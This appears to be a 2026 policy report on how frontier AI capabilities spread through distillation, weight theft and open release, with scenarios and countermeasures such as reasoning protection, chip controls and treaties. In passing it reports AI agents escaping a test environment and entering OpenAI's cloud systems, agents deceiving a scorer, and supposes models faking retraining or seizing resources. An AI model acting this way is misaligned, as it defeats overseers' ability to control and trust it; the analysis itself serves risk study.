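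The same lag could leave a copy much further behind if AI progress sped up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a copy five months behind has 38% of the frontier's horizon. If AI took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, the formula used earlier would leave the same copy with less than one ten-thousandth. The formula isn't reliable at that extreme, but a lag that now looks like near-equality could give the frontier developer a monopoly. But the copies could also do AI research, which would shorten the lag for anyone with enough chips to use them.

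*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that national power will depend on both the capability of a country's AI and the number of chips it can run on. The same would be true of the power of companies and criminal groups. Even if everybody had the same weights, one government might run a billion agents while a village could run only a few.

The offence–defence balance may vary by target and field. Evidence from hacking in 2026 suggests that it favours well-staffed defenders more than neglected ones. A superintelligence might also invent weapons in fields where nobody has built a defence, and one field in which attack is easy could be enough for disaster.

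Superintelligent copies would pose risks whether or not they obeyed their holders. A copy that did whatever it was told would help a murderer as readily as it would help a doctor. If its values were so firm that a murderer couldn't train them away, other holders couldn't change them either, and everyone would depend on the developer having chosen them well.

### A rough balance among many holders

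Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of superintelligence for everyone. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, he argued that the important question is who will have access to it (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). In an August essay, he called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026) and rejected the idea that "extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026).

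In rough outline, the scenario begins when somebody publishes a superintelligent model, or when several rivals build equivalents within weeks of one another. Governments, companies, hospitals and private citizens would then run copies. If an attacker used one, the victims' copies would detect the attack and repair the damage, and other holders would help because they could be attacked next. A government that tried to coerce its citizens would find that they had advice as good as its ministers had. This balance would last because most holders would gain more from trade than from attack.

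The fear behind this position is reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and think it could establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the approach of superintelligence is an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. People with their own copy would at least have some bargaining power.

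A copied model is of little use without chips to run it. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the letter doesn't address a world where everyone has access in name but computing power remains unequal. Suppose the world has 20 million suitable chips. Five companies own three million each, and a million small holders split the other five million equally. Each company can then run 600,000 times as many agents as a small holder, who has only five chips. Together, the small holders have more chips than any one company, but they can use that advantage only if all million of them act together. Publishing the weights would make such a world less concentrated than a monopoly, but about five companies would still hold most of the power.

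The balance also has to survive its first serious failure. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that people with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Casey Newton replies in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that the essay never explains how these checks would handle a harm that nobody can learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Competition restrains a company that fears losing customers, but not an attacker who is willing to die.

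Newton points out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial needs, and discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic. Meta does not publish everything. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an independent board will approve its safety criteria for releases, so the company accepts in principle that some models could fail them.

### Would institutions have time to adapt?

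Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in charge for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that new technology changes society over decades because organisations have to rebuild themselves around it. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

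They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who work with AI, except in a few tasks where speed is decisive. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, and human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI.

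The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this, including the slow spread, the limits on progress and the claim that people can control an AI without making its aims match theirs. If the sceptics are right that nothing will greatly exceed people equipped with AI, the scenarios in this section won't arise in their strong form. But a definition can't settle whether they are right, and progress since 2025 has been fast enough that relying on such a limit would be unwise.

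Narayanan and Kapoor limit the scope of their argument. They leave out military AI, and they concede that promoting open models could unleash an uncontrolled superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. In their 2026 essay, they also stress that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

Slow adoption protects people from a sudden loss of jobs and from managers who hand over decisions too early. But it also means that a hospital may take years to install defences that use a superintelligent copy, while a criminal can use the same copy on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor propose investing in society's defences beforehand, so their optimism depends on governments doing so. They admit that the American government has done little.

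### Repeated catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long. Once it was out, some people would have destroyed cities from hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

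Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

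Copied superintelligence could make mass killing cheap. Someone could ask an obedient copy for a cheap way to kill on a vast scale, and the copy could find one. The method could then spread, either because other people's copies found it too or because the first person posted it online. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. If one in a hundred of them had a suitable copy, more than 80 people could try. Survivors of the first attack couldn't withdraw the copies, so another attack would follow.

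Even an attack that is hard to carry out could threaten civilisation if it were deadly enough. Bostrom gives the example of a biological weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make and kills billions from a single release. He expects civilisation would probably last only a few years after such a weapon became possible. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed against misuse assume that attackers don't have the model's weights.

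Reducing the number of potential attackers helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. If $N$ people are both willing and able to attack, the chance that this is enough is

$$P = \frac{\log_{10} N}{6}$$

With 1,000 such people the chance is 50%. Halving their number to 500 reduces it only to 45%, and reducing it to 17% would mean leaving no more than ten. Bostrom reasons this way when he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce such risks by perhaps 5% or 10%. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who hold copies. A measure that stops half of them from getting a copy would achieve little, but one that stops 99% could help a great deal.

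States could also cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might reveal the positions of nuclear submarines, which now deter a first strike because nobody can find them all. If two rivals both had copies that could do this, each would have reason to fire first in a crisis, so a rough balance of capability would make nuclear war more likely.

The most doubtful step is the claim that there is a cheap method no defence can match in time. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if a superintelligence explained perfectly how to build a nuclear bomb, its user would still lack the plutonium. It might find a way around such an obstacle, but one may not be physically possible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls on dangerous materials and screening of orders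 for synthetic biology, which work no matter who advised the buyer. Those controls would fail against a method that used ingredients nobody had thought to monitor.

### Surveillance, or one dominant power

After a first attack, governments would try to prevent a second. Bostrom finds only two general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: policing that can stop almost any individual in advance, and a global authority that can make states cooperate. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people, or roughly 1% of the world economy.

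This world would come about after a disaster. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Governments would introduce the tags and take control of large computing clusters. Some country would refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, and become a haven for attackers. The others would then force it to comply. Bostrom notes that a sufficiently dominant superpower could do this alone, so the same disaster could produce either a strict international system or an empire.

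He does not recommend the Panopticon. He says his paper gives a reason in favour of such powers without weighing it against the opposing reasons, which include the risks of despotism, conformity and a world government that nobody could remove. Defenders of openness think those reasons are decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that as AI gets cheaper to build, governments would have to restrict more and more people to achieve the same effect, and would want the same powers again for the next dangerous technology.

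It is also unclear whether the surveillance would work. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would produce eight million false alarms to find 8,000 plotters, or a thousand for each plotter. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but a single missed plotter might destroy a city. Another problem is that Bostrom's tags monitor people, so they would show an officer what somebody types but not what an agent does afterwards on a machine in another country.

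A surveillance system takes years to build, but Bostrom thinks a new danger might come with only days of warning. He therefore discusses building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this would make oppression more likely.

Domination by one power has a different flaw, in that it requires a lead others can't close, while this section assumes that copies spread. A state could still dominate if it controlled most of the chips, or if progress were so fast that a copy a few months old was too weak to compete. But trying to prevent one catastrophe this way could start another, because rivals would see it coming. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that seemed about to win, with anything from covert hacking to strikes on data centres.

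### Influence passes to systems nobody directs

Aguirre's essay describes what he fears would happen if anyone released artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that match or exceed human experts in most work. Such systems are weaker than superintelligence, so his argument would presumably apply even more strongly to superintelligent ones.

The scenario begins when people remove the safeguards, because somebody will always want a version without them. Users then give the copies many different goals. Money and computing power help with nearly any goal, so the copies try to acquire both. They earn wages, hire people, argue publicly for their own interests and make more copies. Aguirre compares them to cane toads and kudzu, species that spread through places with no natural defence against them and are extremely hard to remove.

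People might not notice a turning point. Aguirre imagines years of debate about whether AI should practise medicine or run companies, while it is already doing both. Strange events appear in the news, such as huge market disruptions and hacks with no clear culprit. By the time the public demands action, no human institution has enough power to change course. The systems keep improving themselves, and a "successor species" runs the world people live in. He calls this outcome virtually inevitable if AGI is widely released.

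The same result could happen even if every copy were perfectly obedient. A company that lets its AI make decisions without waiting for human approval may outcompete one that doesn't. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while human-run firms grow by 5%. The AI-run firms would overtake the human-run firms after about 22 years. If they doubled in size every year, it would take just over seven.

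Bostrom describes a category of problem in which many people each do something slightly harmful because they gain from it. He suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity to join in. The category fits the handing of decisions to AI well, though Bostrom doesn't apply it that way. Each manager has a good commercial reason to give up a small part of human control, and no single manager gives up all of it.

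"Virtually inevitable" is too strong. An invasive species does well where nothing eats it, but released copies would compete with AI systems that people still controlled and that had far more chips. Copies with different owners and goals would also compete with one another, so they might not combine against humanity. Aguirre answers that their interests would diverge from ours anyway, which is plausible but doesn't show that they would win. The argument also depends on how quickly change happens. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, voters and lawmakers would have decades to set limits, at least if the copies obey.

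Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects. The prototype is some evidence that copies could seize resources for themselves, using stolen computing power instead of a paid account, though it faced no police or rival systems in the laboratory.

### How the assumptions compare

| Scenario | Lag | Inference compute | Offence and defence | Do copies obey? |
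|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough balance | Short for everyone | Many holders have enough to matter | Defenders keep up | Yes |
| Repeated catastrophe | Too short for defenders to prepare | A small amount is enough to do great harm | Attack is much easier in at least one field | Yes, even when the holder is a murderer |
| Heavy surveillance | Short | States can find most of the large clusters | Attack is easier, but police can stop it early | Mostly |
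| One dominant power | Long, or rivals lack chips | One state holds most of it | The leader can disarm its rivals | The leader's system does |
| Lost human influence | Matters little | Copies can earn or steal it | People can't remove the copies | No, or their holders stop deciding |

The rough balance requires the most to go right because it depends on all four variables. If attack is much easier than defence in even one field, wide access leads towards catastrophe, and if chips are concentrated, the balance would become rule by a few. It isn't necessarily the least likely outcome, though, because its conditions may support one another. For instance, cheap chips would help many holders defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on outcomes like these because there are no similar past cases to count or precise model to calculate from. The estimates people do give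 vary enormously.

The outcomes could also follow one another. A balance might hold for some years, fail after one attack with a new disease, and give way to emergency surveillance. The officials running it would need AI to review eight billion recordings, and might gradually leave the decisions to the AI.

### Which present evidence carries over

Copying a model's weights works the same way however capable the model is, so a superintelligence's weights would be as easy to duplicate and as hard to recall as those of present models. More chips would still allow more agents to run, although nobody knows how many chips each agent would need.

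The lag of a few months is much less likely to hold for superintelligent systems. Researchers measured it while laboratories were improving models by methods that their rivals understood and could imitate. A system that designed its own successors might get far ahead of all others, or it might find a method so simple that everyone could catch up.

The successes of current systems are mostly better evidence about a superintelligence's abilities than their failures are. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so it would be rash to expect a similar environment to hold something far more capable. But the beginners who got little help from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial were using models that gave bad advice, which a superintelligence presumably wouldn't do. Earlier models' failures to pass identity checks are also little reassurance about copies that could persuade a person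 to open the account.

Removing refusals may also be harder in a superintelligent model, which might recognise the retraining and behave as if it had worked. Its holder would then believe the copy was obedient, and no test now available could reliably show otherwise.

Limits set by human biology and physical infrastructure should last longer. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an hour, but testing, making and delivering it would still take much longer. Capable robots could speed up that work once someone had built them.

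## Can the copying be stopped or slowed?

Developers and governments can slow the copying, but they probably can't stop it while any capable developer publishes its weights. They can intervene in how people query closed models, how developers store the weights, whether developers publish them, and whether others train equivalent models. Most available measures affect only one or two of the routes by which capabilities spread.

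| Measure | What it slows | Delay it might buy | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding reasoning and blocking extraction | Distillation | Months, if other developers do the same | Lost sales, wrongly blocked customers, less outside research |
| Securing weights | Theft | As long as the security holds | Slower work inside the laboratory |
| Holding back open weights | Open release | Weeks so far, or until somebody else publishes | Users lose the benefits of open weights |
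| Restricting chips | Rediscovery, and training on copied data | Months | Lost chip sales, friction with other countries |
| Cutting off foreign users | Distillation | As long as the ban lasts | In June 2026, every customer lost access |
| A treaty that limits training | All four routes, for future models | Years, if the main powers comply | Intrusive inspection, slower progress |

### Protecting a model's reasoning

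Anthropic has tested how much a copier gains from seeing a model's reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks. It still solved most of the tasks, but the article doesn't give the student's score before training, so it's unclear how much it learned from the summaries.

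Anthropic now protects Claude's hidden reasoning in three ways. First, it restricts access. A customer's software normally sends the whole conversation back with each new request, and copiers used this to try repeatedly to extract the reasoning. On the newest models, accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can no longer edit Claude's earlier turns. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Second, a two-stage classifier looks for extraction attempts and blocks them. Third, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

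Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new safeguards reduce the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that estimate counts reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting many ordinary answers.

Slowing collection tenfold or a hundredfold could make a large copying campaign impractical. The operators linked to Alibaba took about six weeks to collect 28.8 million exchanges. At a tenth of that rate they would need 60 weeks, and at a hundredth, more than 11 years, by which time the model they were copying would be long out of date.

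But Anthropic made the estimate itself, and it can count only the extraction it detects. It published the figure on 12 October, six weeks after the first of these changes took effect for new accounts, so copiers had little time to adapt. A better test would be whether the reduction lasts through the release of several new models.

Measures against copying also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic warns developers that they may need to change software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or to change the model's tools midway. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but an agent may make hundreds of requests in one job. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand and errors were independent, an agent that made 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. The agent's owner also pays for the blocked request.

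Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI estimated for long runs of Claude Opus 4.6, a trillion tokens would bring in $850,000. Newly written text probably makes up more of distillers' traffic than of those runs, and it costs more, so Anthropic probably lost more than this per trillion tokens. A competitor that doesn't block distillers keeps this income, and 许 reports that Anthropic thinks the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing.

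A copier needs only one good model to distil, so if one company defends its model, the copier may just switch to another company's. In February Anthropic called for rapid, coordinated action by companies and governments, partly for this reason. If every closed model were well protected, copiers could still distil the best open-weight model, but that would help them much less to catch up with the frontier.

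### Conversations that other people sell

Copiers can also buy conversations that ordinary users have already had with a model. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that sells access to American models inside China, sometimes for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell Chinese developers logs of their customers' requests and Claude's replies.

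Buying transcripts of users' exchanges with a model is harder to detect than a campaign by a single laboratory because the requests come from people doing real work. Those requests may also make better training data than questions a laboratory invents. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists such purchases among the methods that Anthropic disclosed in September.

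Hiding the reasoning makes future logs less valuable, because a reseller can't record what Claude doesn't show, but it doesn't affect material already collected. Tom's Hardware reports that datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, already circulate on Hugging Face. It also warns that programmers who use an unvetted reseller may be handing over their employer's source code. That gives companies their own reason to keep staff away from these services, which could shrink the market a little.

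### What hidden reasoning costs researchers

Outside researchers read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave a wrong answer or whether it considered cheating. A company that hides the reasoning from copiers usually hides it from these researchers too. Google, for example, replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, so researchers could study only the summaries.

The loss matters for safety. Cotra and others investigated the attack on Hugging Face and used the agents' transcripts to work out that most of the agents were trying to deceive a scorer. That would have been much harder to tell from the agents' actions alone. A developer could give vetted researchers the full reasoning under contract, but it would then be choosing who could scrutinize its models.

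### Keeping weights from thieves

Defences against distillation are useless against somebody who steals the weights. A thief even gets abilities that the developer has never offered to customers.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights would give security staff more time to notice a theft. A closed model the size of Kimi K3 would take a little over six hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but 26 days at a hundredth of that speed.

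That time is valuable because intruders now move quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to go from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The victim wasn't an AI laboratory, and a laboratory should be better defended.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from one that stops amateurs to one that can withstand the most capable states. Outsiders can't easily tell which level a laboratory has reached, because describing its defences in detail would help attackers. In July OpenAI's own agents got into part of its cloud systems. No theft of weights has been reported, but the incident makes it hard to assume that a hostile intelligence service would fail to steal them.

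Stronger security slows a laboratory's own work, because researchers need approval for things they used to do freely and can't easily move models. It protects only closed models, and it can't stop a rival from discovering the same methods independently. But it has fewer critics than the other measures, because companies want to protect their investment and customers lose very little.

### Holding back an open release

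The developer of an open-weight model can first sell access to it as a service, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. Z.AI waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot planned to wait eleven days with Kimi K3. A two-week delay gives outside testers time to examine a model and browser makers time to ship two weekly updates, but it lengthens a four-month lag by only about a tenth.

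A longer wait would cost the developer less than it might seem, because it is the only company that can sell the model during that time. The greater commercial risk is that a competitor publishes something better in the meantime.

The best argument for holding back dangerous models is that a developer can correct too much caution by publishing later, but can't take back weights it has released. Limits also needn't affect most open models, since few of them come near a dangerous level of ability.

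Opponents reply that waiting does harm too. Hugging Face's engineers needed a capable open-weight model on the day of the attack, and a delay would have left them with a weaker one. Deciding which models are too dangerous is also difficult. A threshold based on hacking ability would cover the models most useful to defenders, and a company that sells closed models would benefit from a strict threshold.

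A national limit also applies only to developers in that country. On Raschka's index, the leading American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier in early December than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had banned publication of its most capable models, people could still have downloaded Kimi, and open-weight models would have been no further behind the frontier. A ban would matter more if an American company were about to publish a model better than any Chinese one.

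### How one release undoes everyone else's restraint

The public gets a capability as soon as the first developer that has it publishes the weights. If $T_i$ is the date on which developer $i$ publishes a model with that capability, the date that matters is

$$T_{\text{public}} = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

Suppose four developers reach the same dangerous capability in January, March, June and December. If each publishes at once, anyone can download it in January. If the first three hold back and only the fourth publishes, public access is delayed by eleven months. But if the June developer publishes, the delay is only five months, whatever the December developer does.

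The chance of a release rises with the number of developers, even when each is careful. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of publishing a particular dangerous capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Reducing each developer's chance to 1% would lower the combined chance to about 10%.

The first developer to publish may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers honestly estimate the harm from a release and any of them can act alone, the most optimistic developer determines whether the release happens, even if the other nine have more accurate estimates.

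Once a single model is published, other laboratories can distill from it, and no company can withdraw it. Restraint still delays copying until that release, and it protects any abilities the published model lacks.

### Restricting chips

Governments can control chips more easily than weights because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting round the restrictions through remote access, according to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

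According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in qualifying transactions with American-owned companies.

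"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips across any linked data centres. A leading developer needs far more than that to train its next model and serve its customers.

Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3's weights fit on about 20 H200s, and the 10,000 agents in the earlier example used 500, so either operation could stay under the limit. A criminal group based outside the embargoed countries also wouldn't fall under this part of the rule. Chip controls therefore slow the companies that produce new open-weight models, but do little to stop people from using existing ones.

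The Business Times reported in November, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, what Moonshot expects if it loses overseas chips completely. According to unnamed sources, the time between its major releases would double to a year or more. A rough calculation shows what this could do to the lag. If a new open-weight model is $L_0$ behind the frontier on the day it comes out, and the next one comes out after a gap $G$, the average lag in between is

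$$\bar{L} = L_0 + \frac{G}{2}$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on release. If the rule lengthened the time between releases from six months to twelve, the average lag would rise from about five months to eight, or more if each new model also started further behind. This assumes that Moonshot is the only developer at that level. The increase would be smaller if another company with enough chips published a comparable model between Moonshot's releases.

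The controls cost chip makers and data centres some of their sales, create friction with countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. A fixed limit also weakens over time, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power.

### Cutting off foreign users

The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was more drastic, because it barred foreign nationals from using them. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 13 June 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on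 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Uren thinks the order probably would have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the two models, but only because nobody else could use them either. It lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have delayed copiers by much. It may also have given foreign companies a reason to prefer open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

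The November chip rule also removed a category for AI model weights from American export law. The category came from a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce, so its removal changes little in practice. But it suggests that the government now expects to control chips more than weights.

### Punishing distillation

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with companies, help them develop good defences, and "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren finds this feeble and thinks penalties against particular companies would deter more. Alibaba, for example, does business in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. But in June the government held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing.

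Penalties would work best against large companies that want to do business in America. They would have little effect on the resellers, who can close one service and open another. Uren expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because there is so much money in it.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they decide on new restrictions. That makes sense for measures that could do harm, such as trade sanctions. If Lambert is right that distillation contributes less than American officials think, sanctions could damage relations with China and gain a delay of only a few weeks. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, but defences such as Anthropic's can start before anyone does.

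### Agreements between states

No single country can control all the developers that might publish a dangerous model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose adapting the methods states use to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips as they do fissile material, help companies protect their model weights, and require safeguards on models that could help someone build weapons. The aim is to keep such capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

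Rivals don't need to trust each other very much to agree not to release dangerous models. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. China and the United States might similarly agree not to publish models that could help a small group start a pandemic, while still competing in everything else. Such an agreement could prevent these capabilities from spreading through open releases for as long as both countries kept to it. Each would lose the influence it gains when people abroad build on its best open models. That loss may matter more to China because its developers lead in open weights.

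The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop dangerous models from being built. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

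The proposed limit would require developers to use much less computation for training than they already do. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the limit.

If the agreement worked, it would cover all four routes, because nobody could steal, distil, publish or rediscover a model that nobody had trained. It would also delay any medicines or other benefits that more capable models might bring, and would need inspectors in data centres and limits on what scientists may study. MIRI admits that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

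The agreement couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded. Running Kimi K3 on 20 H200s would exceed the 16-chip limit, so inspectors could in principle find the larger installations, but many smaller models would run on unmonitored machines. Better training methods would also weaken the cap. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a permitted run of $10^{24}$ operations would produce a model that would have taken $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ at the start. Partly for this reason, MIRI's proposal also restricts research. That restriction would be much harder to verify, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without many chips.

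## What would preparation require?

Slowing the spread of a capability helps only if people use the time to prepare. Their defences must be working before the delay ends, because after that anyone with suitable hardware can use the capability and nobody can withdraw it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer expect to keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals.

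### How much time defenders have

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. The condition for using it successfully is

$$R \le L + F$$

Here $R$ is the time from the decision to act until a defence works where people need it, $L$ is the lag, and $F$ is the time between a forecast good enough to act on and the capability's first appearance. $F$ is negative if people notice the capability only after it appears. With a lag of four to seven months, work on a defence that takes a year has to begin five to eight months before any model has the capability.

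Toner proposes lengthening the buffer with short delays before open release and better forecasts, for instance from trials that measure how much models help people make biological weapons. But Toner thinks governments can't restrict a dangerous capability forever, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

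Defenders also have to prepare for models that are still improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks models can complete fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the faster pace, models at the end of a one-year project could handle tasks almost six times as long as at the start.

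*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change what models can do, or who gets them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. People can adapt by making a harmful use harder to attempt (avoidance), by stopping an attempt from succeeding (defence), or by limiting the damage if it succeeds (remedy). A company worried about fraudulent emails could keep staff addresses private, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents to mislead a thief who gets in anyway.

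| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Prosecute attackers across borders | Fix flaws and share warnings | Keep backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |
| Engineered disease | Screen orders for DNA | Clean indoor air and wear respirators | Develop vaccines and treatments quickly |
| Unsupervised agents | Check who rents computing power | Detect agents that nobody is supervising | Shut them down and repair the damage |

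Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A society that slow would fall far short of the condition above.

### Hacking: many flaws found, few fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the best-documented attempt to use the lag for defence. It began nearly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

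Many partners fix their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws remain. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which other people maintain, for flaws and publishes a separate count of those findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
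| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a partner firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
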